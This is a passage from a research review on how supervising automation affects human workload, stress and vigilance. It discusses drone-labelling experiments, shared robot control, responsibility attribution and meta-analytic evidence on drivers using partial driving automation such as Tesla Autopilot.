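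They also predicted the order of the results. Remembering letters has little in common with judging positions on a screen, so resource theory implies that it should interfere less than remembering dots or watching for a letter. Two of the 120 possible orders fit the theory, and the results for each measure followed one of them. Helton and Russell put the probability of this happening by chance at 2 / 120, or 0.017.

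That number probably overstates the support for resource theory. Almost anyone would expect rest to come first and uninterrupted work last, which leaves only six possible orders. Two of those fit the theory, so a random choice among the six would match one time in three. The advantage of rest is better evidence than the exact ranking. But the whole session lasted about seven minutes and required a judgment every 1.2 seconds, which is very different from supervising a car that almost never makes a mistake.

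Evidence on second tasks is more divided. In experiments from 2011 and 2013, Helton and Russell found that detection declined more steeply when people also had to hold words or positions in memory. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* reports the same general pattern and adds that lack of sleep makes it worse. But *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites evidence that people performed better with two tasks than with one easy task. Saxby and colleagues cite a study in which an interactive trivia game reduced drivers' fatigue, and Mishler and Chen found that drivers caught more hazards when they heard a few easy questions.

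The kind of second task may explain much of the difference. Holding something in memory competes continuously with watching, whereas an occasional question leaves most of the drive free and might make the driver more alert. If so, resource theory holds for tasks that compete continuously, and the underload view holds for small interruptions in an otherwise empty hour.

### Is monitoring mindless?

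The psychologist Ian Robertson and colleagues argued in 1997 that repetitive monitoring makes people mindless, meaning that they respond out of habit and stop paying full attention. They devised the reversed task that Grier and colleagues gave to half of their quality inspectors, who pressed a key for every good part. People who described themselves as absent-minded did worse on this task, which seemed to support the theory.

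Grier and colleagues reasoned that if the reversed task makes people mindless, it should feel easier and less stressful than the standard one, but it did not. The inspectors also thought more about how well they were doing, with scores rising from 0.20 standard deviations below the questionnaire's norm before the watch to 0.56 above it afterward. Grier and colleagues concluded that vigilance is effortful, not mindless.

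This is good evidence that the inspectors found the job hard, but weaker evidence that they kept paying attention to it. Each comparison of workload or stress involved only 16 people per version, so it could have missed a moderate difference. People can also daydream for part of a watch, realize they are doing badly and become distressed about it.

The inspectors' mistakes could also reflect lapses of attention. In the reversed task, they wrongly rejected 15.8 percent of good parts, or about 30 of the 190 in each ten-minute block, compared with 3.0 percent in the standard task. Grier and colleagues think the inspectors had trouble switching between pressing and holding back. But inspectors rejected a part in the reversed task by not pressing the key, so an inspector whose mind had drifted would also have rejected it. If the part was damaged, the same lapse would count as a correct detection,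 which might help explain why detection declined less in the reversed task.

### How an easy task can be tiring

*Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that low arousal, the explanation offered by early underload theories, could account for missed signals but not for the effort, tiredness and stress that people report when monitoring. Underload is easier to reconcile with these reports if the demands of a task are separate from the effort of staying with it. For example, noticing that a red diamond has turned into an arrow takes almost no thought, but staying awake and watching for the change during an hour in which nothing happens may take a lot of effort, and more as the supervisor gets drowsier.

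Saxby and colleagues offer a similar explanation for passive fatigue. Each gust of wind prompts a driver to pay attention to the road. In an automated car, nothing does, so the driver has to keep deciding to pay attention, and gets tired from struggling to give the task the attention they know it needs. The drivers in automated cars did not report avoiding the task more than the others did, and they said they focused on it about as much as normal drivers. They seem to have become disengaged even though they were still trying.

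An older experiment that Grier and colleagues cite provides some evidence that sustaining attention takes effort. Absent-minded people did as well as others on a standard vigilance task but rated it as more mentally demanding. They may have had to work harder to stop their minds from drifting.

The main evidence against this explanation is that drivers using automation in Saxby and colleagues' study gave low workload ratings even after 50 minutes. If they were struggling to stay alert, their ratings should arguably have risen. The overall TLX score might have hidden an increase in effort, because it also includes physical demand and time pressure. Alternatively, 50 minutes might have been too short. Researchers could test this by asking drivers to rate separately how hard it was to watch the road and to stay awake.

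The explanation is plausible but not yet well tested. It suggests that someone supervising a very reliable machine might benefit from an occasional small task that lets them keep watching it, while someone who has to judge a doubtful event every few seconds needs rest. Extra work meant to prevent boredom could easily make the second person's performance worse.

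## The view that stress depends on choice, control and responsibility

The relief, strain and underload views all explain a supervisor's state by the amount and kind of work that automation leaves. The fourth view puts more weight on whether the supervisor chose the automation, can switch it off and will be blamed if something goes wrong. Suppose two people supervise the same kind of car on the same motorway. One switched the automation on because she was tired of heavy traffic, and she can switch it off whenever she likes. The other drives for an employer who requires him to use it and will blame him for any crash. On this view, the second driver will be more stressed, even though both have the same road to watch.

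*From Tool to Agent* (2026) points out that the person using an AI system is not always the one who chose how much it does on its own, or the one who answers for the result. A clean test of how choice, control or responsibility affects stress would change only one of them and keep the work the same. Most experiments also change the work, which makes their results harder to interpret.

### Appraisal and job control

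One theory behind the view comes from the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman. According to *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (Alami, Paja and Tiwari, 2026), the theory holds that stress arises when people judge that a situation demands more than their resources can meet, a judgment called an appraisal. An off switch could count as a resource and so make supervision less stressful, even for someone who never uses it.

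Borghini, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *A multimodal and signals fusion approach*, draw a related distinction in air traffic control between high workload, which can feel like a challenge, and stress, which involves feeling threatened. As background, they name reduced control over one's own activity as a major cause of stress in controllers, but their experiment measured responses to stressful events and did not isolate the effect of control.

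The other theory, Robert Karasek's job demand-control model, concerns whole jobs more than single moments. It sorts jobs by how much they demand and how much say the worker has (Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues, 2022, *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*).

| | Little control | Much control |
|---|---|---|
| High demands | Stressful job | Active job |
| Low demands | Passive job | Quiet job |

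Karasek thought that active jobs were the healthiest and that both stressful and passive jobs carried health risks. Monitoring a reliable machine without control over what it does looks like a passive job. Bainbridge's bored but responsible operators are harder to classify, because responsibility could count as a demand even when nothing is happening.

Control has a more complicated role in later models. In the job demands-resources model, control is one of several resources, another being support from colleagues, and automation can be either a demand or a resource. In Peter Warr's "vitamin" model, people can have too much control. If Warr is right, leaving every decision to the human may not be the least stressful arrangement.

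### Who makes the decision

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) compared four arrangements for who made the decisions in a simulated military search. Forty-one people each worked with four drones on four five-minute missions. The drones photographed possible targets, and each had to be labeled friendly, enemy or neutral. The drones' labels were right about 92 percent of the time. Each person worked under all four arrangements, in varying order.

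| Arrangement | The person's part in labeling | Distress | NASA-TLX workload | Targets correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Labels every target | 10.12 | 61.17 | 84.3% |
| Advice | Labels every target after seeing a suggestion | 10.58 | 60.78 | 85.0% |
| Consent | Confirms or changes a label already selected | 7.43 | 54.04 | 89.1% |
| Veto | May review and change labels already in force | 8.04 | 52.56 | 88.5% |

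The researchers measured distress with the short stress questionnaire and summarized the effect of the arrangement with partial eta squared:

partial eta squared = variation due to the arrangement / (that variation + unexplained variation)

The figure was 0.21 for distress and 0.12 for workload. Rebensky and colleagues did not test whether the two figures differed from each other, so the results don't establish that who decides matters more for distress than for workload. Such a difference would seem to support the fourth view, but it wouldn't show why distress changed.

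The comparisons between pairs of arrangements fit the relief view better than the idea that keeping control protects people from stress. People were most distressed when they had to make every decision themselves. Manual and advice were each significantly more distressing than consent and veto, and workload differed between the same pairs. Advice had the highest average distress, but it did not differ significantly from manual.

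Advice may have failed to help because people still had to inspect each picture and pick the label. Consent saved them some of that work and left them the final decision, so both views can explain the low distress score under consent.

The comparison between consent and veto is more favorable to the fourth view. Workload was slightly lower under veto than under consent, but distress was slightly higher. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that people may have disliked being responsible for decisions the drones had already made, and one participant complained of "not having any control and just reviewing". Neither difference was significant, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. Participants also did not choose their arrangement, and the missions were far too short to show the effects of months of such work.

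*Give Me a Choice* (2024) reports a larger experiment that separated workload from the feeling of control. Its 274 participants watched ten short videos from a delivery drone. Each video led to a critical situation, such as strong wind or a low battery, and participants had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI system could block some of them, leaving six, four, two or one available. In the first nine situations, the correct action was always available.

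People with only one available action felt less autonomous than everyone else and rated the task as less demanding than people with four or six actions did. Having only one action did not measurably reduce their motivation. People with two actions felt about as autonomous as those with six, which suggests that a small but real choice may be enough for people to feel autonomous. The researchers also asked about stress but left it out of their analysis, so the result shows that people notice a loss of autonomy but not whether it distresses them.

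### Negotiating control with an assistant

A person and a machine can also share the same controls, with the machine taking over from time to time. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people operate two robot arms by moving a pair of handles while watching a camera view. Ten worked without help, ten received help based on the geometry of the task, and ten received help when software judged from their face, heartbeat and movements that they were frustrated, stressed, tired or sad. When the help began, the software took over one arm, and that arm's handle moved in the operator's hand.

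In the first task, putting three blocks into a cup, the unassisted group rated its mental workload at 4.3 out of 10, while the assisted groups rated theirs at 5.9 and 6.2. The researchers attribute the higher ratings to operators having to get used to the assistant and negotiate control with it. Some operators concentrated so hard on the camera view that they missed the messages announcing help, which led to minor conflicts over the controls.

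This is plausible, but Liang and colleagues did not measure negotiation, and their other ratings make the idea a little doubtful. The assisted groups felt more in control overall (6.5 and 7.4, compared with 5.8 for the unassisted group), whereas a struggle over the controls should arguably have made them feel less in control.

The effort of learning an unfamiliar system may be enough to explain the result. In the second task, fitting test tubes into a rack, the gap in workload shrank to about half a point, perhaps because people were adapting, though it could also have shrunk because the task was hard for everyone. The study suggests that sharing control adds workload at first, but it doesn't establish this, because each group had only ten people and these ratings weren't tested for significance.

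### Choosing when to hand over

Liang and colleagues' operators did not choose when help arrived. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, cites research in which people felt more in control and more satisfied when they started the delegation themselves. Delegation started by the system could provoke reactance, or resistance to a loss of freedom. Army aviators likewise hand over control either voluntarily or because they have to. However, greater satisfaction does not necessarily mean less stress, and the evidence from driving is less encouraging.

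Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues (2010), in *Simulator Methodologies for Investigating Fatigue and Stress in the Automated Vehicle*, concluded that letting drivers decide when to use automation did not seem to protect them from fatigue. In an experiment by the same group, drivers could choose full automation for five minutes at a time. Matthews reports that distress rose more among the 44 who used it than among the 49 who did not, even though the users had chosen it.

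This is a problem for the simplest version of the fourth view, but it doesn't show that the automation caused the distress. Drivers who were already becoming upset may have switched the automation on for relief. Matthews raises the possibility that distress and automation use increase each other. Drivers given the option of automation also reacted more slowly to a sudden traffic event than drivers without it. Self-selection is a weaker explanation for that result because the researchers decided who had the option.

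A comparison between users and non-users can't show whether chosen automation is better than forced automation. To test that, researchers could pair each driver who has a choice with one who doesn't, and switch on the second driver's automation whenever the first driver chooses to use it, so that both get automation at the same times. Choice might still help, but the existing results suggest that choosing automation doesn't prevent passive fatigue, which makes sense if the fatigue comes from having too little to do.

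### The sense of agency

The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) tested how this sense changes as automation increases. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise steered a simulated aircraft away from other traffic. This took three steps: deciding on a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to carry it out. The researchers compared four levels of automation: no steps automated, only the first, the first two, and all three.

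After nine trials at each level of automation, people rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the maneuver. The ratings fell with each increase in automation, partly because people really had done less.

The researchers therefore added an indirect measure based on an illusion called intentional binding. People tend to perceive the time between a movement and its effect as shorter when the movement is voluntary than when it is involuntary. In each trial, participants estimated the time between the command taking effect and the message showing whether the conflict was over. Their estimates got longer as automation increased, although the real delays were the same at every level.

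At three of the four levels, people pressed the same button just before this interval. The difference among those three levels must therefore come from the earlier steps, so choosing and setting a heading seem to contribute to the feeling of control. The effect was clear for delays of 1.5 and 2.25 seconds but not for 0.75 seconds. Berberian and colleagues did not measure stress, so a weaker sense of agency could have been unpleasant, neutral or a relief.

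The sense of agency can also rise when a machine does more. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) had 60 people, across two experiments, use a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target while a computer secretly corrected part of their error. People felt more in control when the computer removed 33 percent of the error than when it removed none, and the feeling began to decline only when the correction exceeded 90 percent.

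People seem to take good performance as a sign of their own control as long as their movements still have some effect. This might explain why the assisted operators in Liang and colleagues' study felt more in control. This idea applies less well to people supervising a self-steering car, because they make no movements for the machine to improve.

### Responsibility without control

Some evidence suggests that people feel less responsible when they lose control, which could make supervisors calmer. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a review of research on people and AI agents, describes an experiment in which people felt less agency when following coercive orders than when choosing freely. The review links this to a weaker sense of responsibility.

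The delivery drone experiment produced a similar result. Its final situation ended in a crash whatever people chose. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't blame me* that people with only one available action felt less morally responsible for the crash than people with two or more. Having more than two actions made no significant further difference.

A supervisor is in a worse position if other people don't make the same allowance. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people wrongly assign responsibility to someone who had limited control over what an automated system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of its nearest human operator.

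One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so operators relied on misleading readings, concluded there was too much water, and shut off the remaining backup pumps. The press initially blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to accounts that leave out the designers who decided what the operators could see and the managers who had ignored recurring faults.

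Three Mile Island and the other accidents she discusses illustrate the idea, but they don't show how often such blame occurs or that supervisors feel stressed because they expect it. Experiments on blame bear mainly on the first point. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports an experiment in which people judged cases with a morally bad outcome and held a human more responsible if the teammate was an AI system than if it was another human.

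People assign blame partly according to who has control. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites a study in which people held the human less responsible as vehicle automation increased, partly because the human seemed to have less control. But it also cites research in which people still held the occupants of fully automated cars partly responsible, on the grounds that they should have foreseen the harm. A supervisor who feels less responsible may therefore still have good reason to worry about blame, apart from any legal duty.

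*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against placing people in chains of AI agents merely to absorb liability. This is an ethical argument, and it would hold even if those people felt no stress.

The most direct evidence on how such responsibility feels comes from Alami and colleagues' interviews with 21 people at a Danish software company, a year after it began adopting AI tools. One had to write code he didn't know how to write. Knowing that an AI tool would propose solutions removed the stress of facing the task, but he doubted whether he could stand behind the result. "It eases the load, but it increases the anxiety of doing something wrong," he said. The researchers call this accountability anxiety.

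His account is an example of workload and stress moving in opposite directions in the same person. It can't show how common this is or how strong the anxiety gets. The interview guide included a question about being responsible for code one did not write, which may have encouraged such answers. The company was also rating its staff on how far they had adopted AI, and some feared for their jobs, so the anxiety may have had sources other than responsibility.

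### Automation at work as a stressor or a resource

If a lack of control harms people over time, the harm should show up in large surveys of workers. Niehaus and colleagues analyzed answers from 6,153 employees in Germany, who reported how often technology gave them instructions, for example about the next step in their work. The researchers treated computer and communication systems separately from machines and tools. Each coefficient below is the change in an outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in such instructions.

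| Outcome | Instructions from computer systems | Instructions from machines |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to organize one's work | −0.147 | −0.055 |
| Freedom to choose how to do a task | −0.125 | −0.068 |
| Repetition of the same steps | 0.179 | 0.187 |
| Information overload | Not significant | 0.131 |
| Physical exhaustion | Not significant | 0.101 |
| Emotional exhaustion | Not significant | Not significant |
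| Feeling drained | Not significant | 0.071 |

Workers who took more instructions from technology had less control over their work. But instructions from computer systems had no significant link to any sign of burnout, and instructions from machines had only weak links, the largest corresponding to about 1 percent of the variation in physical exhaustion. This counts against a strong form of the demand-control model, in which low control should do noticeable harm by itself. Niehaus and colleagues suggest that other resources, such as support from managers or colleagues, may make up for the lost control.

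The survey tests job control in general better than it tests delegation, because following a computer's instructions is different from supervising a computer as it does the work. A survey taken at one time also can't establish cause and effect, and people exhausted by a job may have left it before the survey.

Which tasks the machine takes over probably matters too. Niehaus and colleagues cite an interview study in which automating repetitive tasks did not reduce workers' autonomy, and automating less interesting tasks could increase it by leaving more time for valuable work. This fits the early survey cited by Bainbridge, which linked lower stress to a controllable process. In the German workplaces, however, Niehaus and colleagues found that in a substantial part of automation, technology made the decisions and people carried them out.

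## Does partial automation change a driver's workload?

Partial driving automation is the best-studied test of the four views, which predict different changes when a driver switches it on. Researchers have compared it with manual driving dozens of times, often on public roads.

| View | Workload ratings | Heart | Detection responses | Gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | Lower | Slower, more variable | Faster | On the road, often further ahead |
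| Strain | Higher | Faster, more regular | Slower | On the road |
| Underload | Lower or unchanged | Slower, more variable | Slower, especially late in a drive | Drifting away from the road |
| Choice and responsibility | Lower for drivers who want the automation, higher for those who must use it | Calmer for drivers who want it | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

Neither response times nor heart activity alone can distinguish between the strain, relief and underload views. Strain and underload both predict slower responses, and relief and underload both predict calmer heart activity.

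### Tesla owners and newcomers on Dutch motorways

Stapel and colleagues tested 16 drivers in a Tesla Model S on Dutch motorways in 2017. Eight were Tesla owners, nearly all of whom used Autopilot every day, and eight had never used driving automation. Each person drove with and without Autopilot on the eastern side of the Amsterdam ring road, which has dense traffic and many on- and off-ramps, and on a straight, quiet motorway where drivers usually got stuck behind a truck. Each drive lasted about ten minutes, and for five of those minutes the driver also did a detection response task with tones instead of vibrations.

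| Drivers and road | Workload rating (0–100), manual | Workload rating, automated | Response time, manual | Response time, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners, busy road | 48 | 24 | 491 ms | 548 ms |
| Owners, quiet road | 32 | 10 | 386 ms | 379 ms |
| Newcomers, busy road | 43 | 43 | 460 ms | 532 ms |
| Newcomers, quiet road | 30 | 25 | 420 ms | 451 ms |

The owners rated their workload about 23 points lower with Autopilot, while the newcomers rated it about the same with and without it. But drivers responded to the tone 38 milliseconds more slowly on average with Autopilot, which normally indicates a higher cognitive load. For comparison, Stapel and colleagues cite 52 milliseconds as the delay that ordinary manual driving adds. The slowdown with Autopilot was 64 milliseconds on the busy road and 13 on the quiet one. This difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.065),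 so automation plausibly adds the most load in complex traffic, but this is not established.

Stapel and colleagues concluded that attentive monitoring takes more thought than driving by hand, and that experienced users underestimate this. They doubted that the slow responses came from underload, because drivers did not report being sleepier with Autopilot on, their responses did not get slower over time, and the slowdown was larger on the busy road, where boredom should be less of a problem.

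The contrast between roads seems the most persuasive of these reasons. The other two are weaker, because a driver can be wide awake but inattentive, and five minutes of tones leaves little time for a decline to appear. The drivers were also told to stay attentive and had a safety instructor beside them, so the results apply to Autopilot used as intended. An owner commuting alone may monitor it less carefully and have a lower workload.

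The owners' low workload ratings also need some caution because Stapel and colleagues recruited the owners through a Tesla forum, and one was the safety instructor himself. Their ratings may reflect general satisfaction with the car. People who find automation relaxing are also more likely to buy a Tesla, so the difference between the groups doesn't prove that experience lowers perceived workload. The study found no effect of automation on heart rate or heart rate variability, but the finger sensor was sensitive to how people held the wheel.

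### Four cars on American highways

A much larger comparison, *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands* (Lohani, Cooper and colleagues, 2021), found no significant difference. It tested 71 people aged 21 to 64 who were new to partial automation. They drove on two Utah highways in the same four makes of car that Lohani and colleagues used in a later study of how reliable the measures are. The researchers measured changes in heart rate and RMSSD relative to the first two minutes of each 20-minute drive.

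Automation had no significant effect on heart rate (p = 0.82), RMSSD (p = 0.19) or response time (p = 0.10). Since a nonsignificant result can simply mean that a study was too small, Lohani and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two models account for the data:

Bayes factor = probability of the data under the model with automation / probability of the data under the model without it

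A value of 1 means the data were equally probable under both models. The values were 0.0002 for heart rate, 0.0004 for RMSSD and 0.0002 for response time. A value of 0.0002 means the data were 5,000 times more probable under the model without automation, which Lohani and colleagues described as extreme evidence for no difference.

That description is too strong for response time. The model with automation also allowed the effect of automation to differ between age groups, between cars, and between combinations of the two, which added eight terms in total. Adding terms that don't improve a model's predictions lowers its Bayes factor, so much of the evidence may be against this complicated pattern rather than a simple average slowdown. Responses were slower with automation in seven of the eight combinations of age group and car, by about 14 milliseconds on average. A rough calculation from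 the published test result puts the odds in favor of no average slowdown in the single digits, not the thousands.

Still, the study is good evidence against a large change in newcomers. *This is your brain on autopilot* (McDonnell, Simmons and colleagues, 2023) reported a companion analysis of brain activity with the same number of drivers and the same four car models. It found no significant difference in frontal theta power, which tends to rise with mental effort, or in parietal alpha power, which tends to fall when people are visually engaged.

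The drivers' answers suggest that they took monitoring seriously. They tended to agree that they could relax with the automation on, but denied that it made them bored or let them daydream. They did not clearly agree that it reduced the stress of driving. They agreed most strongly that they would not feel comfortable using it without monitoring it closely. They could have been more alert than an ordinary owner would be after a few months, because the cars were unfamiliar and a research assistant sat beside them.

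### After six weeks of practice

McDonnell, Crabtree and colleagues (2024), in *This is your brain on autopilot 2.0*, examined whether the novelty of the system was keeping drivers engaged. They tested 30 drivers who were new to the system before and after they had used a partially automated car for their daily commute. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) describe the project more fully in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*. The commuting period lasted six to eight weeks, and both tests included a fairly straight highway and a winding mountain highway.

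| Highway and test | Response time, manual | Response time, automated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, before practice | 431 ms | 476 ms | 45 ms |
| Straight, after practice | 419 ms | 439 ms | 20 ms |
| Mountain, before practice | 435 ms | 483 ms | 48 ms |
| Mountain, after practice | 434 ms | 479 ms | 45 ms |

Responses were slower with automation throughout. Practice cut the difference by more than half on the straight highway but barely changed it on the mountain highway. This fits Stapel and colleagues' finding that supervising seemed to place no extra demand on experienced users on a quiet road but did on a busy one.

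The reported significance levels probably overstate how certain the slowdown is. The analysis covered tens of thousands of individual button presses and allowed for some drivers being slower overall, but not for automation affecting some drivers more than others. With only 30 drivers, a few who found the automation demanding could shift the average considerably.

Neither theta nor alpha brain activity differed significantly between manual and automated driving, before or after practice, so these measures gave no evidence that automation increased load. They might have missed smaller differences, however. Theta clearly distinguished driving from sitting in a parked car, but not one highway from the other. Alpha did distinguish the highways, but only just, so it might have picked up a substantial change in visual engagement.

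It is unclear why drivers responded faster after practice. Strayer and colleagues interpret the faster responses as a sign that drivers were attending less to the road. But drivers could also have become better at monitoring, so that the same supervision took less effort. The difference matters for safety, but response times alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The drivers' behavior on their commutes is consistent with both. They used the automation more than 70 percent of the time. The car issued more warnings as they gained experience, which Strayer and colleagues take as a sign of more relaxed monitoring. In surveys, drivers said that the automation made driving less stressful, increasingly so over the weeks, and that they had become more comfortable letting their minds wander. They also did more side activities over time, but this increase was not specific to automated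 driving.

In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) compared commutes on which drivers had to use the automation, had to drive by hand, or could choose. Vasta and Biondi report that signs of fatigue on video were more common when automation was compulsory than when drivers could choose, but no more common than when manual driving was compulsory. They suggest that the burden may come more from being forced to use automation than from the automation itself.

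That would support the view that stress depends on choice. But drivers with a choice used the automation less when the road was demanding, so the two conditions also differed in when drivers used the automation. An explanation based on compulsion would also have to account for why drivers showed as much fatigue when they had to drive by hand.

### The 2025 meta-analysis

Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis is the best current summary of the evidence. It covers 41 studies (19 on real roads and 22 in simulators) with 1,482 participants. They expressed each result as a standardized mean change, which is roughly the difference between automated and manual driving divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the table, a positive value means the measure was higher with automation, whereas Vasta and Biondi used the opposite sign.

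| Outcome | Average change with automation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, all measures | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Workload ratings | −0.23 | −0.49 to 0.04 |
| Workload, bodily and brain measures | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| Workload, behavioral measures | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Looking away from the road | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Side activities, all studies | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
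| Side activities, simulators | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Side activities, real roads | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

The overall effect on workload is close to zero, and the interval rules out anything but a small average change. The effect did not differ significantly between road and simulator studies, so it doesn't seem to depend on drivers feeling safe in a simulator. Vasta and Biondi also found that larger effects tended to come from less precise studies, which is a sign of publication bias. If some null results did go unpublished, the true average differences may be even smaller.

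The type of measure did make a difference. Ratings leaned toward lower workload with automation, while behavioral measures, nearly all of them detection response times, leaned toward slightly higher workload. Stapel and colleagues found the same split within one experiment. However, only two of the eight studies with behavioral measures, the Dutch study and the one on practice, found a significant effect on their own.

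Workload ratings varied more between studies than chance would explain, partly because some studies gave drivers a second task. In the five studies with a second task in both kinds of driving, ratings were lower with automation by 0.58, a medium effect. In the twelve without one, the difference was only 0.06 and not significant. This helps reconcile the meta-analysis with the 2014 review by de Winter and colleagues, in which ratings fell much further when drivers also had to compare figures on a display. Automation apparently makes it easier to do something else while driving, but makes little difference to how hard driving feels without a second task.

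There is stronger evidence that drivers look away from the road more with automation on. They looked less at the road and mirrors and more at the instrument panel and elsewhere, and this result showed no sign of publication bias. The evidence on side activities is weaker because it depends heavily on three simulator samples, and the average effect on real roads was small and not significant. However, many road studies had a researcher in the car or restricted phone use, so they may underestimate what drivers do when alone.

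Looking around more isn't always a sign of inattention. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* explains that drivers who steer by hand use their gaze to guide the wheel, and that this link breaks when the car steers. It also cites an experiment in which drivers looked further ahead with automatic steering. Some measures in the meta-analysis, such as how widely gaze spreads from side to side, could reflect useful scanning of this kind. Long looks at a touchscreen are harder to explain this way. In Biondi and Jajo's road study, which Vasta and Biondi include, 30 drivers responded to the detection task equally fast with and without automation, but with it on they spent more time looking away from the road and looked at the touchscreen for longer.

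Vasta and Biondi propose that drivers regulate their own workload by looking for something more interesting to do when supervision demands too little, just as a driver may pick up a phone at a red light. This could explain why attention shifts away from the road even though average workload stays the same. It remains a hypothesis because averages can't show whether the drivers who looked away were the ones whose workload had fallen. To test it, a study would need to track demand and gaze in the same person and check whether glances away from the road follow a drop in demand.

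### Two readings of a slow response

Researchers disagree about why drivers in automated cars may be slow to press the button in a detection response task. The usual explanation is that supervising the car takes attention. Stapel and colleagues argued for this, and Strayer and colleagues went further, suggesting that drivers may pay more attention to the road with automation than without it. The alternative explanation is that supervising is so undemanding that drivers disengage from everything, including the button.

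Some of the same researchers have supported both interpretations. Vasta and Biondi describe a 2018 road study in which detection performance also got worse with automation. Biondi, Lohani, Strayer and others, who wrote that study, interpreted the decline as a sign of lower workload. Strayer and his colleagues interpreted a similar slowdown in the practice study as a sign of higher workload.

Responses tend to be fastest at moderate levels of demand and slower when demand is very high or very low, so a slow response could reflect either extreme. Lohani and colleagues therefore expected slower responses whether automation made drivers stressed or drowsy, and used heart rate and RMSSD to tell the two states apart.

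The detection task may also change the state it is meant to measure. Biondi, Balasingam and Ayare (2021), in *On the Cost of Detection Response Task Performance on Cognitive Load*, found that doing the task widened people's pupils about as much as adding a demanding memory task, and raised their workload ratings. Stapel and colleagues' drivers also rated mental demand higher with the tones (37 percent) than without them (32 percent). Both results add to the concern that the task keeps bored drivers alert and so hides underload.

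Measuring what drivers notice on the road is most likely to settle the dispute. If their responses are slow because they are concentrating on traffic, they should notice at least as many hazards as when driving manually, but if they have disengaged, they should notice fewer. Researchers could test this by asking short, unannounced questions about nearby vehicles during matched manual and automated drives, but rarely enough that the questions don't keep drivers alert.

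Parietal alpha is a more practical second choice because it doesn't interrupt the drive. It is ambiguous by itself, but less so in combination with response times:

| Driver's state | Detection responses | Parietal alpha | Hazards noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working hard at supervision | Slower | Lower | As many or more |
| Disengaged | Slower | Higher | Fewer |
| Comfortable, with attention to spare | Faster | Higher | As many or more |

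The practice study found slower responses but no significant change in alpha, which doesn't clearly support any of the three. A simulator study of 48 people by Zhang and colleagues, which Vasta and Biondi include, points more clearly to disengagement on long drives. Overall, responses and alpha did not differ between manual and automated driving, but after 40 minutes, responses were slower and alpha was higher with automation.

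Workload ratings, heart rate and pupil size are less suitable for resolving conflicting results, because each is hard to interpret in an automated car. For example, Bosurgi, Pellegrino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Road Geometry and Driving Automation on Pupil Diameter* that the shape of the road and the driver's role can influence pupil size at the same time.

*When Context Dominates* (2026) also found that having less to do doesn't always lower arousal. In its experiment, drivers who only monitored the automation reported a higher workload, sweated more and had more activity at the front of the brain than drivers who also had a conversation or a memory task. The researchers suggest that drivers who expected to have to take over may have neglected the side task and watched the road. That could explain why the side task didn't add to their workload, but it explains less clearly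 why their workload was lower. The drivers who only monitored were not in the calm, idle state that the underload view describes.

Both readings are probably right, but under different conditions. Higher load better explains results from short drives in busy traffic with a researcher watching, and disengagement better explains those from long, quiet drives.

### Opposite effects and an average of zero

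If both readings are right, automation can change drivers' workload even when the average change is zero. For example, it might lower the ratings of half the drivers by 10 points and raise those of the other half by 10. Testing more drivers would narrow the confidence interval around zero but wouldn't reduce the difference between the two halves.

The type of system could produce effects like these. Tesla users interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* said that Autopilot reduced the mental work of motorway driving, but that FSD Beta, an early test version of Tesla's more capable system, increased their mental workload because they had to supervise it constantly. Both systems met SAE's definition of partial automation. These are users' impressions, and newer versions may be less demanding, but a study that averaged the two systems could easily have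 found no effect.

The effect of automation can also depend on when in a drive researchers measure it. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues divided drives in the same four models of car into eight successive periods. Vasta and Biondi report that response times did not differ overall between manual and automated driving, but rose faster over time with automation. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) found in *Mental workload accumulation effect of mobile phone distraction in L2 autopilot mode* that workload in the two kinds of driving converged as a drive went on.

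Pooling different measures can also make compatible results appear to conflict. Vasta and Biondi treat a smaller brain response to sounds as a sign of higher workload. In Solís-Marcos and colleagues' simulator study, drivers using automation rated the task as less demanding and had smaller brain responses. By Vasta and Biondi's rule, these results count as evidence for both lower and higher workload, so they partly cancel out. But if the drivers had disengaged, that could explain both results.

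A better estimate would show how much the effect of automation varies between drivers. Each person would need to make several manual and several automated drives, so that researchers could separate lasting differences between drivers from ordinary variation between trips. Lohani and colleagues' study comes close because each driver drove all four cars both manually and with automation, but a driver's reaction to a particular car would be hard to separate from chance.

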